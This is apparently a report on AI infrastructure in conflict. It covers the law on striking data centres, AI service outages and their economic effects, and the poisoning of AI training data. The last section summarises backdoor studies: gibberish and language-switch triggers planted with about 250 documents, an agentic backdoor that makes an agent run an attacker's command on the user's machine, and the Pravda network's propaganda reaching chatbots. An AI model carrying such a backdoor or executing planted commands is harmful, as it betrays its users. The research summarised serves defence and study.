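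Some lawyers are stricter than the ICRC. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, because a bomb cannot pick out the military servers. The usual reply is that the bomb is aimed at the building, which is a military objective. Moffet and Travers have a stronger argument if the servers count as separate objects. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, leans towards that view. It divides a data centre into the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications, and calls for a separate assessment of each.

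Staff at a shared data centre are normally civilians, so an attacker must count their expected deaths when judging whether a strike is proportionate. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive enemy could claim that an engineer takes a direct part by refining a model for identifying military targets.

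### Why backups matter

In the convoy example, the strike achieves little because the army has copies elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think that hitting one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, so the building remains a military objective. But because the advantage is small, less civilian harm is enough to make the strike excessive.

By contrast, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states that military advantage must be assessed without regard to any backups. Both positions have a weakness. If the army's software switches to another site within seconds, it is hard to name the concrete advantage that Klonowska and Schmitt say the law demands. UNIDIR's rule would let an attacker claim an advantage that it knows it won't get. An attacker that intends to destroy all the copies has a better argument, because it could judge the advantage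 of all the strikes together.

Civilian backups, by contrast, make a strike easier to justify because they reduce the harm it does to civilians. If the university and the film archive keep copies abroad, an attacker can more easily call the harm to them proportionate. Organisations should still make backups, but these don't give the data centre any more legal protection.

### Is data an object?

Servers are objects, and nobody disputes that smashing them is damage, but lawyers disagree about whether the data stored on them is also an object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) explains that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, settles the question. On the traditional reading, an object is something people can see and touch, which excludes data.

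The main argument against the traditional reading is that it leaves a large gap. If data is not an object, hackers could wipe a country's pension records without breaking any machines, and the ban on attacking civilian objects would not apply. According to the article, Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of data-destroying software during the war in Ukraine. But if data is an object, some of it can also be a military objective, and UNIDIR raises the possibility that an army could then attack military data by destroying part of the building that holds it.

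The dispute over whether data is an object affects how much civilian harm an attacker must count in a drone strike. Amazon's customers in Bahrain permanently lost whatever they had stored only there. If data is an object, the harm includes those records as well as the ruined machines, which Amazon can replace. The question may matter little under the American and Israeli view of shared buildings, which already leaves the civilian contents of a building out of the count if the building qualifies as a military objective.

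### What lawyers concluded about the Gulf strikes

Klonowska and Schmitt wrote eleven days after the first strikes and declined to give a final verdict. They concluded that Iran broke the law if no military was using the Amazon buildings or was almost certain to use them. They found no public evidence of such use. American rules require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception, so the Gulf sites were unlikely to hold much of it. Military use of the sites to run AI was more plausible, because armies want fast answers and long distances add delay. They also didn't know what Iran knew, how much civilian harm the strikes had caused, or whether any military had kept its work separate from civilian work.

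Moffet and Travers used the same public facts and called the strikes "likely war crimes". This goes further than saying Iran broke the law, because a war crime requires a person who intentionally attacked civilians or civilian objects. They reached no conclusion about the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran, which they date to 5 March, because too little information was public. The Revolutionary Guard's reported link to one of those sites would help justify the strike if the Guard was using the site for military work, but ownership alone would not.

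The best evidence against Iran is the Guard's statement that it attacked to find out what role the sites played. The law requires an attacker to establish this before it strikes. If the Guard didn't know, the attack was illegal even if an American targeting model was running in one of the buildings. But this evidence is a line from state media, and Iran may have had intelligence it has not published.

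### The Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia's stated reason fits the legal test, because a building that processes intelligence for the armed forces contributes to military action. Russia would still have to show that each building did this work and that the harm to civilians was not excessive.

President Zelensky's justification, that Ukraine responds in kind, does not meet the test for a lawful target. Schmitt notes that Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. If a Yandex site was civilian, Russia's earlier strikes on Kyiv did not make it a lawful target. Ukraine needs evidence that the Russian military used the site or was going to.

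*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both governments' justifications. According to ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet with an interest in stressing Ukraine's legal problem, the paper found that Ukraine's strikes may have been illegal because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* cautions that outsiders seldom have all the information an attacker had.

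Ukraine might argue instead that Yandex supports the Russian economy, which pays for the war. The United States accepts a version of this argument for "war-sustaining" industries such as oil exports, but many other states and lawyers reject it. Even if the argument is valid for oil, it is hard to extend to Yandex's taxi and chatbot services.

Ukraine also can't treat Yandex as a single target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes this point about a campaign of 21 strikes on Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. A warehouse that handles drone parts can be a lawful target, but that doesn't make the whole company one. Likewise, proof that the Russian army used Yandex's site in Sasovo would not justify the strike on its site in Vladimir.

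### Should militaries keep out of civilian clouds?

The law also requires the defender to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from attacks. Traditionally this has meant keeping barracks and arms depots away from homes. Moffet and Travers argue that states must also keep military computing physically apart from civilian data centres, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty goes that far. In *Data Centers at War* (2026), Klonowska and Schmitt stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts.

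Some military computing is already kept separate from civilian computing. Microsoft and Amazon run cloud regions that only the Pentagon can use, according to The Intercept, and Amazon makes self-contained mobile data centres for the Pentagon. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre. Klonowska and Schmitt write that when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

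Militaries object to separation mainly because they would lose capability. Israel argues that large technology companies give it advanced chips and storage that it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. Buzatu, who favours separation, accepts that commercial systems are often better and quicker to deploy, and expects armies to become more dependent on them. The objection has legal weight because the success of military operations is a factor in deciding what is "feasible".

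Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, say that many cloud providers cannot at present fully separate military work from civilian work, for instance when a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else. Providers often use software to keep customers apart on shared machines, which protects civilians if hackers break into the military's account but not if a missile hits the building.

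Separation also makes military AI easier to target. If an army moves its AI into five dedicated buildings, its opponent can attack them with few civilians nearby, whereas the same work is harder to find among hundreds of commercial sites. This is a military reason to share sites, but it's a poor answer to the legal argument, because sharing protects the army by passing the risk to hospitals and banks that may not know they share a building with it.

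Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armies that can't separate their computing from civilian computing could at least avoid sites that support critical civilian services such as health care and banking. An army could then share a data centre with a film archive, for example, but not with a hospital. The cloud company would have to know which of its customers provide critical services and keep their work out of the army's building, even when it moves other work around.

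## What happens when a widely used AI service is lost

Ukraine's strikes stopped Yandex's voice assistant from working in some Russian homes, but no enemy has yet cut users off for long from a service the size of ChatGPT. But accidents, hackers and the American government have cut people off from widely used AI services, and those losses give some idea of what a deliberate attack could do.

Short failures are common. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The 17 providers that build their own models had 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, averaging 3.6 hours. Of these, OpenAI's add up to 887 hours and Anthropic's to 838, or about 5% of the period for each company if few overlapped. Many users would have noticed much less than that, because often only some requests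 fail during a disruption.

The losses below were longer or wider than usual.

| Date | AI services affected | Cause | Length of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 November 2023 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface | Traffic flood | Several hours, spread over three days |
| Late January 2025 | DeepSeek | "Malicious attacks", according to the company | Several days |
| 19–20 October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Alexa+ | Software defect at Amazon | 14.5 hours |
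| 18 November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude | Database change at Cloudflare | About 5.5 hours |
| 12 June–1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | US export controls | Nearly three weeks |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex | Network maintenance at a supplier | Nearly 7 hours |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok | Several faults, with no confirmed link | Half an hour to 3.5 hours |

### Traffic floods

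ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface failed repeatedly between 7 and 9 November 2023. The first explanation was exceptionally high demand, but on the evening of 8 November OpenAI wrote in *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) that it was dealing with "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", a flood of traffic like the one that hit Estonia in 2007. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023) that a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan had claimed responsibility on Telegram and complained that OpenAI was biased over the fighting in Israel. The Telegram claim is weak evidence, but if it is true, hackers with a political grievance interrupted ChatGPT for several hours without having to break into it.

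The disruption at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lasted longer. On 27 January 2025 the company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations, though existing users could still log in, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) puts the disruption at several days. DeepSeek did not name an attacker. *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dates the first attacks to 3 or 4 January and lists American addresses among the sources. As in Estonia, someone elsewhere could have hijacked the computers at those addresses.

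DeepSeek's app had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, so genuine new users were also arriving in huge numbers, and outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble they caused. The company restricted sign-ups, which protected its existing customers but turned new ones away in the week when much of the world was first hearing about it. Losing those sign-ups would have helped a commercial rival more than an enemy state.

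### Accidents at shared suppliers

An Amazon cloud outage began just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database. Software could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that relied on it failed. The database errors lasted less than three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), but other parts of the cloud kept failing until the following afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity among the services that went down, along with Disney+, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo.

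A month later, on 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare briefly took ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline. Cloudflare keeps copies of websites in data centres around the world so that pages load quickly, and SiliconANGLE estimates that it serves about 20% of all websites (*Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). Its network began returning error pages to visitors after it changed the permissions on one of its own databases. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, ruled out malicious activity "of any kind".

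Neither accident damaged a single AI chip, but rival AI services failed together because they shared a supplier.

Wu reports that where AI developers gave a cause for a disruption, 27% of cases came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or changed setting, 19% from too much demand, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. Most attacks would presumably fall in the remaining 5%. But 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause, so these percentages describe a small and possibly unrepresentative share of failures. Companies may also be more willing to disclose a bug than a break-in.

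### The largest AI outages of 2026

OpenAI's status page recorded roughly 166 incidents in about nine months, including four in four days in late July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). Most were minor, such as a little over two hours of errors and delays on 2 June (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, OpenAI had two short outages in one morning because a new setting didn't work with the running version of an internal service.

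The outage of 23 July was more serious. According to OpenAI (2026), it began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, when a supplier's routine network maintenance affected equipment outside its intended scope and cut off traffic to and from a region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and the supplier had reversed its change by 11:26 a.m. The supplier's automatic defences against traffic floods then switched on in additional regions and discarded traffic, causing a second wave of failures that lasted until 2:26 p.m. Blocking traffic also caused some of Estonia's disruption in 2007, but the operators there were responding to an attack.

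On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. These counts include only people who complained, so the number affected was probably much larger.

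Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it in 34 minutes, though it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported the company's apology to those partners the same day. Because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, the apology suggests that the Memphis outage may have caused the loss of Claude. It wouldn't explain OpenAI's routing error, and no company has confirmed a common cause.

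### A loss by legal order

The longest loss in the table began on 12 June 2026, when the United States sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic presumably couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, since an account or internet address doesn't show nationality.

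The government first relaxed the order by letting some "trusted" American organisations return to Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Then, on 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

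This loss lasted more than sixty times as long as the outage of 23 July. Engineers couldn't shorten it because a legal order, rather than a technical fault, had caused it. The order covered only two models, so the loss was narrower than an outage, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor. There is little public evidence of how many did either or how much work they lost.

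The US government can order an American company to cut off access to a model, which a hostile state can't do, and its reasons may have nothing to do with many of the users affected. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) attributes Washington's closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse them. A hospital in Portugal that had built its records system on Fable 5 would still have lost the model.

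### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

To measure the effects of losing an AI service, researchers need to compare people who lost it with similar people who still have it. A ban in Italy made this possible in 2023. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on the grounds that there was no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. The ban lasted about four weeks, while the rest of Europe kept its access.

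Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, data on Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed Italians turning to tools to get around the ban.

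*Beyond Code* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for open-source developers. It finds that Italians' productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

The estimated falls in output of 50% and 6.4% cover different lengths of time, which may explain the gap between them. The ban covered about 18 Italian working days. Two days at half output followed by 16 normal days would average out to a 5.6% loss, close to the 6.4% estimate. The match could be luck, because the studies sampled different programmers and measured output differently. Still, both results are consistent with a sharp disruption that people soon learned to work around.

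Neither figure shows what happens when people have no AI at all. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban. Italians who got round the ban could still use ChatGPT, which they couldn't have done if someone had disabled the service. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had rebuilt their work around it.

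### Trading during AI outages

Wu studied a later and more automated group of users, traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. It records every trade and every new program, along with the account responsible, so a researcher can tell when traders release new software and when their existing software trades. Wu notes that earlier studies of outages and markets relied on one or two AI providers and didn't record what caused each failure.

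The study follows 8,997 accounts that run automated trading strategies, such as buying a token on one exchange and instantly selling it for more on another. It estimates how many of them release a new trading program on the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic and on each of the next three days. The number is 67% of its usual level on the first day, 82% on the second, 66% on the third and 123% on the fourth, when delayed programs seem to come out. The four-day average is about 85%, so some of the work was still missing after four days, though the true loss over that period could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%.

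Trading programs that were already running kept trading during outages. Purchases and sales between exchanges ran at 99% of their normal rate, a difference that was not statistically significant. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and a large AI model takes seconds to respond, so traders use AI to write the programs but not to make the trades.

The ledger doesn't show who uses AI, so Wu infers the link from timing. The best evidence for it is that the same traders released other kinds of program at nearly their usual rate during outages, which makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation. One result that doesn't fit is that forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell during outages to between about a fifth and a half of their normal level, depending on which days Wu used for comparison. These sales happen only when prices move enough, so the outages may have coincided with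 calm markets, but Wu's tests couldn't settle whether they did.

### What office workers did instead

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days, write at least five diary entries a day and then give an interview. Most were students. The others included a junior developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

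Participants went back to Google and found it tiring to think up search terms. Some put tasks off until the study ended, worked overtime or accepted a lower standard. One graduate student stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Several disliked asking other people for help because they worried about being a nuisance, although two who did ask found the answers better than a chatbot's. Participants also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

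A study of ten volunteers can show what people do without AI, but not how often they do it or what the consequences are. The volunteers also knew when the study would end, which makes it easier to postpone tasks. One said she wouldn't have signed up if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, but some people will have such deadlines during a real outage.

Experience with an AI tool may make its loss less disruptive in some jobs. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned its routines. By contrast, the junior developer in the Korean study said that after a long time copying code he didn't fully understand, he was "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

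### How much agents change the picture

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI's agents passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026, when the company had 900 million users in all. The Next Web argues that losing an agent partway through a task is more disruptive than losing a chatbot, because it disrupts all the work the agent was managing rather than just a conversation.

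Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent is paying 1,000 suppliers when the service fails. It has sent 600 payments but recorded only 580. Staff have to find the 20 unrecorded payments before restarting the job, or the agent will pay those suppliers twice. Losing a chatbot while drafting a letter would be less disruptive, because staff could write the letter themselves or wait.

Agents are also more likely to be interrupted, because their tasks take longer. OpenAI had 175 disruptions of at least an hour in the 22 months that Wu's registry covers, or one every 91 hours. If disruptions begin at random, the chance that one begins during a question that takes ten seconds to answer is about 1 in 33,000. For an eight-hour task, the chance is about 8%, although many disruptions would affect only some of the agents at work. Well-designed software saves its progress and can resume where it stopped, so the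 wholesaler avoids much of the problem if it has bought such software.

The traders' experience suggests that the effect of an outage depends on when an organisation needs the model. A company that used AI to write its payroll program can still pay people during an outage, but a company that uses an AI agent to run payroll can't, at least until someone remembers how to do it by hand. As the use of agents grows, more companies need the model to be available for their daily work.

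Measurements don't yet show much sign of this. Wu compared the same months of 2025 and 2026 and found no clear difference in how much the number of new trading programs fell on the day of an outage. But the margin of error was very wide, and the comparison covers only writing software, where agents replace the fewest people who would otherwise be doing the job live.

### What a state would gain

Roughly 41% of Americans use generative AI for work. By a rough calculation, if they all lost it for a five-day week and produced 6.4% less, as the Italian programmers did, the country would lose 2.6% of that week's work, or about an hour per worker. If they instead lost half their output for two days and then recovered, the loss would be a little over three hours per worker, compared with eight for a public holiday.

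These figures may be too high, because programmers probably rely on AI more than most people do and people would catch up on some of the lost work later. But they may be too low, because the use of agents is growing and more companies have let go of the staff who used to do the work. Even if the true figure were several times larger, a week without AI would be an expensive nuisance for a rich country, and none of the earlier attacks on civilian networks forced a government to change its policy.

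An attacker could do real harm in places where an outage is much more damaging than average. After NotPetya, customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The equivalent today would be a benefits office or an ambulance service that relies on one model and no longer has the staff to do the model's work. An outage might also be most useful to an attacking state in the first days of a war, as with Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities.

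An attacker might avoid blame for a while, because AI services fail often and companies explain few of the failures. In November 2023, the first explanation for a flood of traffic to ChatGPT was the service's popularity. A failure could also be wrongly blamed on an attacker. Three American AI services failed together on 3 September for reasons that are still partly unclear. Had this happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, some people in Washington would have assumed that China was responsible.

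### Could anyone keep a service down?

Providers recovered from the accidental outages of 2025 and 2026 within hours, mostly by undoing a change. Their data centres were intact and nobody was obstructing the repairs. An intruder who understood the system could interfere with the repairs, or wait for the service to return and disable it again. An attack could therefore last longer than these outages did, although they are a good guide to how far a failure can spread.

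Attackers have already flooded AI services with traffic, but this leaves the equipment unharmed, and a provider can filter the traffic or, as DeepSeek did, limit access until the flood subsides. A group of hackers could plausibly take a major chatbot offline for a few hours. Keeping one down for weeks would probably require physical damage to several sites, as at Yandex, or the kind of deep, well-hidden access that Volt Typhoon sought in American utilities. A state might already have such access, though there is no public evidence that one does.

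Users can limit the damage by switching to another service. One of the Korean participants habitually moved from ChatGPT to Grok when the first answer didn't satisfy. In Wu's registry, at least one of the 17 model developers had a disruption during 2,215 of 15,600 hours, or about one hour in seven. Their individual disruptions total only slightly more, about 2,600 hours over a period two weeks longer, so they mostly happened at different times. Someone with accounts at two providers would usually have found one of them working. A company whose software calls one particular model has to retest every instruction on another model to switch, which is hard to do in an afternoon without preparation.

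An attacker who wanted to deprive a whole country of AI would have to disable several providers at once or a supplier they share. Users switching to the surviving services could then overload those too. Two such suppliers, Cloudflare and Amazon, have each accidentally taken several AI services offline, and both restored them within a day.

AI-assisted hacking helps attackers, though probably more with breaking in than with keeping a service down. Models that can write and test software for hours can do much of the skilled work that used to limit how many targets a group could attack. The trading data offer a loose parallel. As AI made code easier to produce, the number of accounts trading between exchanges roughly quadrupled in under two years, from 914 to 3,749 a quarter. Over the same period, the number using a strategy that also requires private information and special access fell from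 207 to 133. If hacking follows that pattern, many more groups will be able to attempt an intrusion, but only a few states will carry out operations that need years of patience and hidden access.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first and repair systems faster, but only while they have access to them. On 23 July, ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its coding agent Codex all had errors at the same time. An engineer at another company who relied on Codex to fix urgent faults would have had to work without it that morning, while an attacker running a model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

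A state could therefore plausibly interrupt one large AI service for hours, and perhaps for days. A nationwide loss lasting weeks is much less likely outside a war, because the attacker would have to keep disrupting several companies while they all repaired their systems. The June withdrawal, which one government caused with a single order, came closer to that length than any known cyberattack on an AI service.

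## Tampering with AI models and the data they learn from

A hostile state might prefer to corrupt an AI service rather than shut it down, partly because nobody may notice the wrong answers, or start repairs, for months.

Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, also argues in Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) that victims of tampering may never blame anyone. If a factory's AI inspector passes faulty parts, for example, the cause looks like an ordinary software defect. He adds that if many organisations build on the same model, one fault reaches them all, and that because nobody has fired a missile or visibly broken in, there is no clear moment at which to retaliate.

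The harm can grow when the victim finds out. Suppose forty hospitals use one supplier's models to check drug doses, and one hospital discovers a planted fault in its model. The other thirty-nine can't tell from their records whether their models are sound, because a well-made fault doesn't affect ordinary answers. They all go back to checking doses by hand, so tampering with one model has put forty out of use. An attacker who wants to destroy trust might not need to tamper with any model, because a false claim of tampering is easy to make and very hard for the model's owner to disprove.

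Corrupting a model also has drawbacks for the attacker. A fault planted years in advance may not survive the rest of the model's training, or may turn up in a product that the attacker's own citizens use. And an attacker can't use a secret fault to frighten a government into changing its policy.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page might influence a model. Researchers worry most about backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In earlier poisoning experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below in 260 billion tokens of training text, which would make large models hard to poison.

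Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). At the standard setting, each model learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also tried the two smaller sizes with half and double the standard amount of clean text, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

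The researchers planted a harmless fault, meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase. To check for it, they had the models continue 300 passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, which was only 0.00016% for the largest model with 250 documents. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the smaller share.

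The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and for fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a finished model with a smaller set of examples. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The result may not extend to leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before the model was trained to be a helpful assistant, and they didn't test whether the fault would survive that training. They also put the documents straight into the training data, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that getting text into the data is the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

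*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly concludes that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* goes too far when it concludes that contaminating a rival's training data is now "a low-cost method of sabotage". The study it summarises, by Clancy and Naugle, only lists poisoned data as something to add to later versions of their model.

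### Harmful faults, and whether they last

The most worrying follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a fault that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the initial training text, and the fault survived when they used clean data to turn the models into agents. They tried each test request 32 times. With one kind of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 600 million. With another kind of trigger, even the largest model did so for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests of ability.

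That took a lot more poisoned text than the gibberish did. The 92.7% came from poisoning 0.1% of the text, about half a million documents. When the researchers used 2,500 short documents, about as much text as Souly's 250, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So a small amount of poisoned text can create a harmful fault that works occasionally, but nobody has yet made a reliable one with so little.

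In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would end up in a model's training data. They simulated each step, from collecting the pages to filtering them, and found that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. A state could manage that, though someone might notice. The estimate is based on one openly published filtering system, and the big companies' private ones may be stricter or looser.

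Graf's team also tested how long the effect lasts, using text that favoured one company over its rival. In their largest model, of 1.3 billion parameters, heavy poisoning raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Training the model on clean data to act as an assistant reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu's team found.

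A possible explanation is that clean training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, without changing its response to a trigger that the clean data doesn't contain. That can't be the full explanation, because in one setting in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences disabled a triggered backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. In Hu's models, the same kind of training barely changed the success rate. Nobody can yet predict which faults will last.

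A saboteur might instead want to make a rival's model slightly worse at everything, and for that the share of bad text does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of models, one clean and one poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Poisoning raised perplexity by a relative amount of roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If a were 1, diluting the same bad documents in twenty times as much text would cut the damage to a twentieth. Larger models were more sensitive to a given share, which partly offsets the effect of dilution. Even so, an attacker who wants a general decline has to add more text as the training data grows, which may not be necessary for a simple backdoor.

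### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known attempt to influence AI through planted text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. It started in April 2022 and had 150 sites by March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Writing for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, they argued that the articles were meant for chatbots more than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Moscow propagandist, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". They also tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims 33%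 of the time.

Seven weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by other researchers in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, usually without endorsing its claims. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions on topics that hardly any other source had covered, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers call these gaps "data voids". They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including in its figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Those criticisms are fair, although 13 questions are a thin basis for estimating a general rate.

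None of these audits establishes that the Pravda network has altered a model in training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a link to a Pravda site shows that the search found the page, but does not show whether the network's articles changed the model's weights. A company can remove a site from its search results in an afternoon, but it might have to retrain a model to remove something the model has learned.

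Measurements from late 2026 still range from under 10% to about 70%, mainly because researchers ask different questions:

- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tested five leading models and found much lower rates than the early small studies. They report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that they collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% matched Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.
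- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately looked for topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.

Both results can be right, because GDI measured something near the worst case, and most people rarely ask about subjects that only propagandists have written about. But a state can create such a subject by inventing an event that no one else describes.

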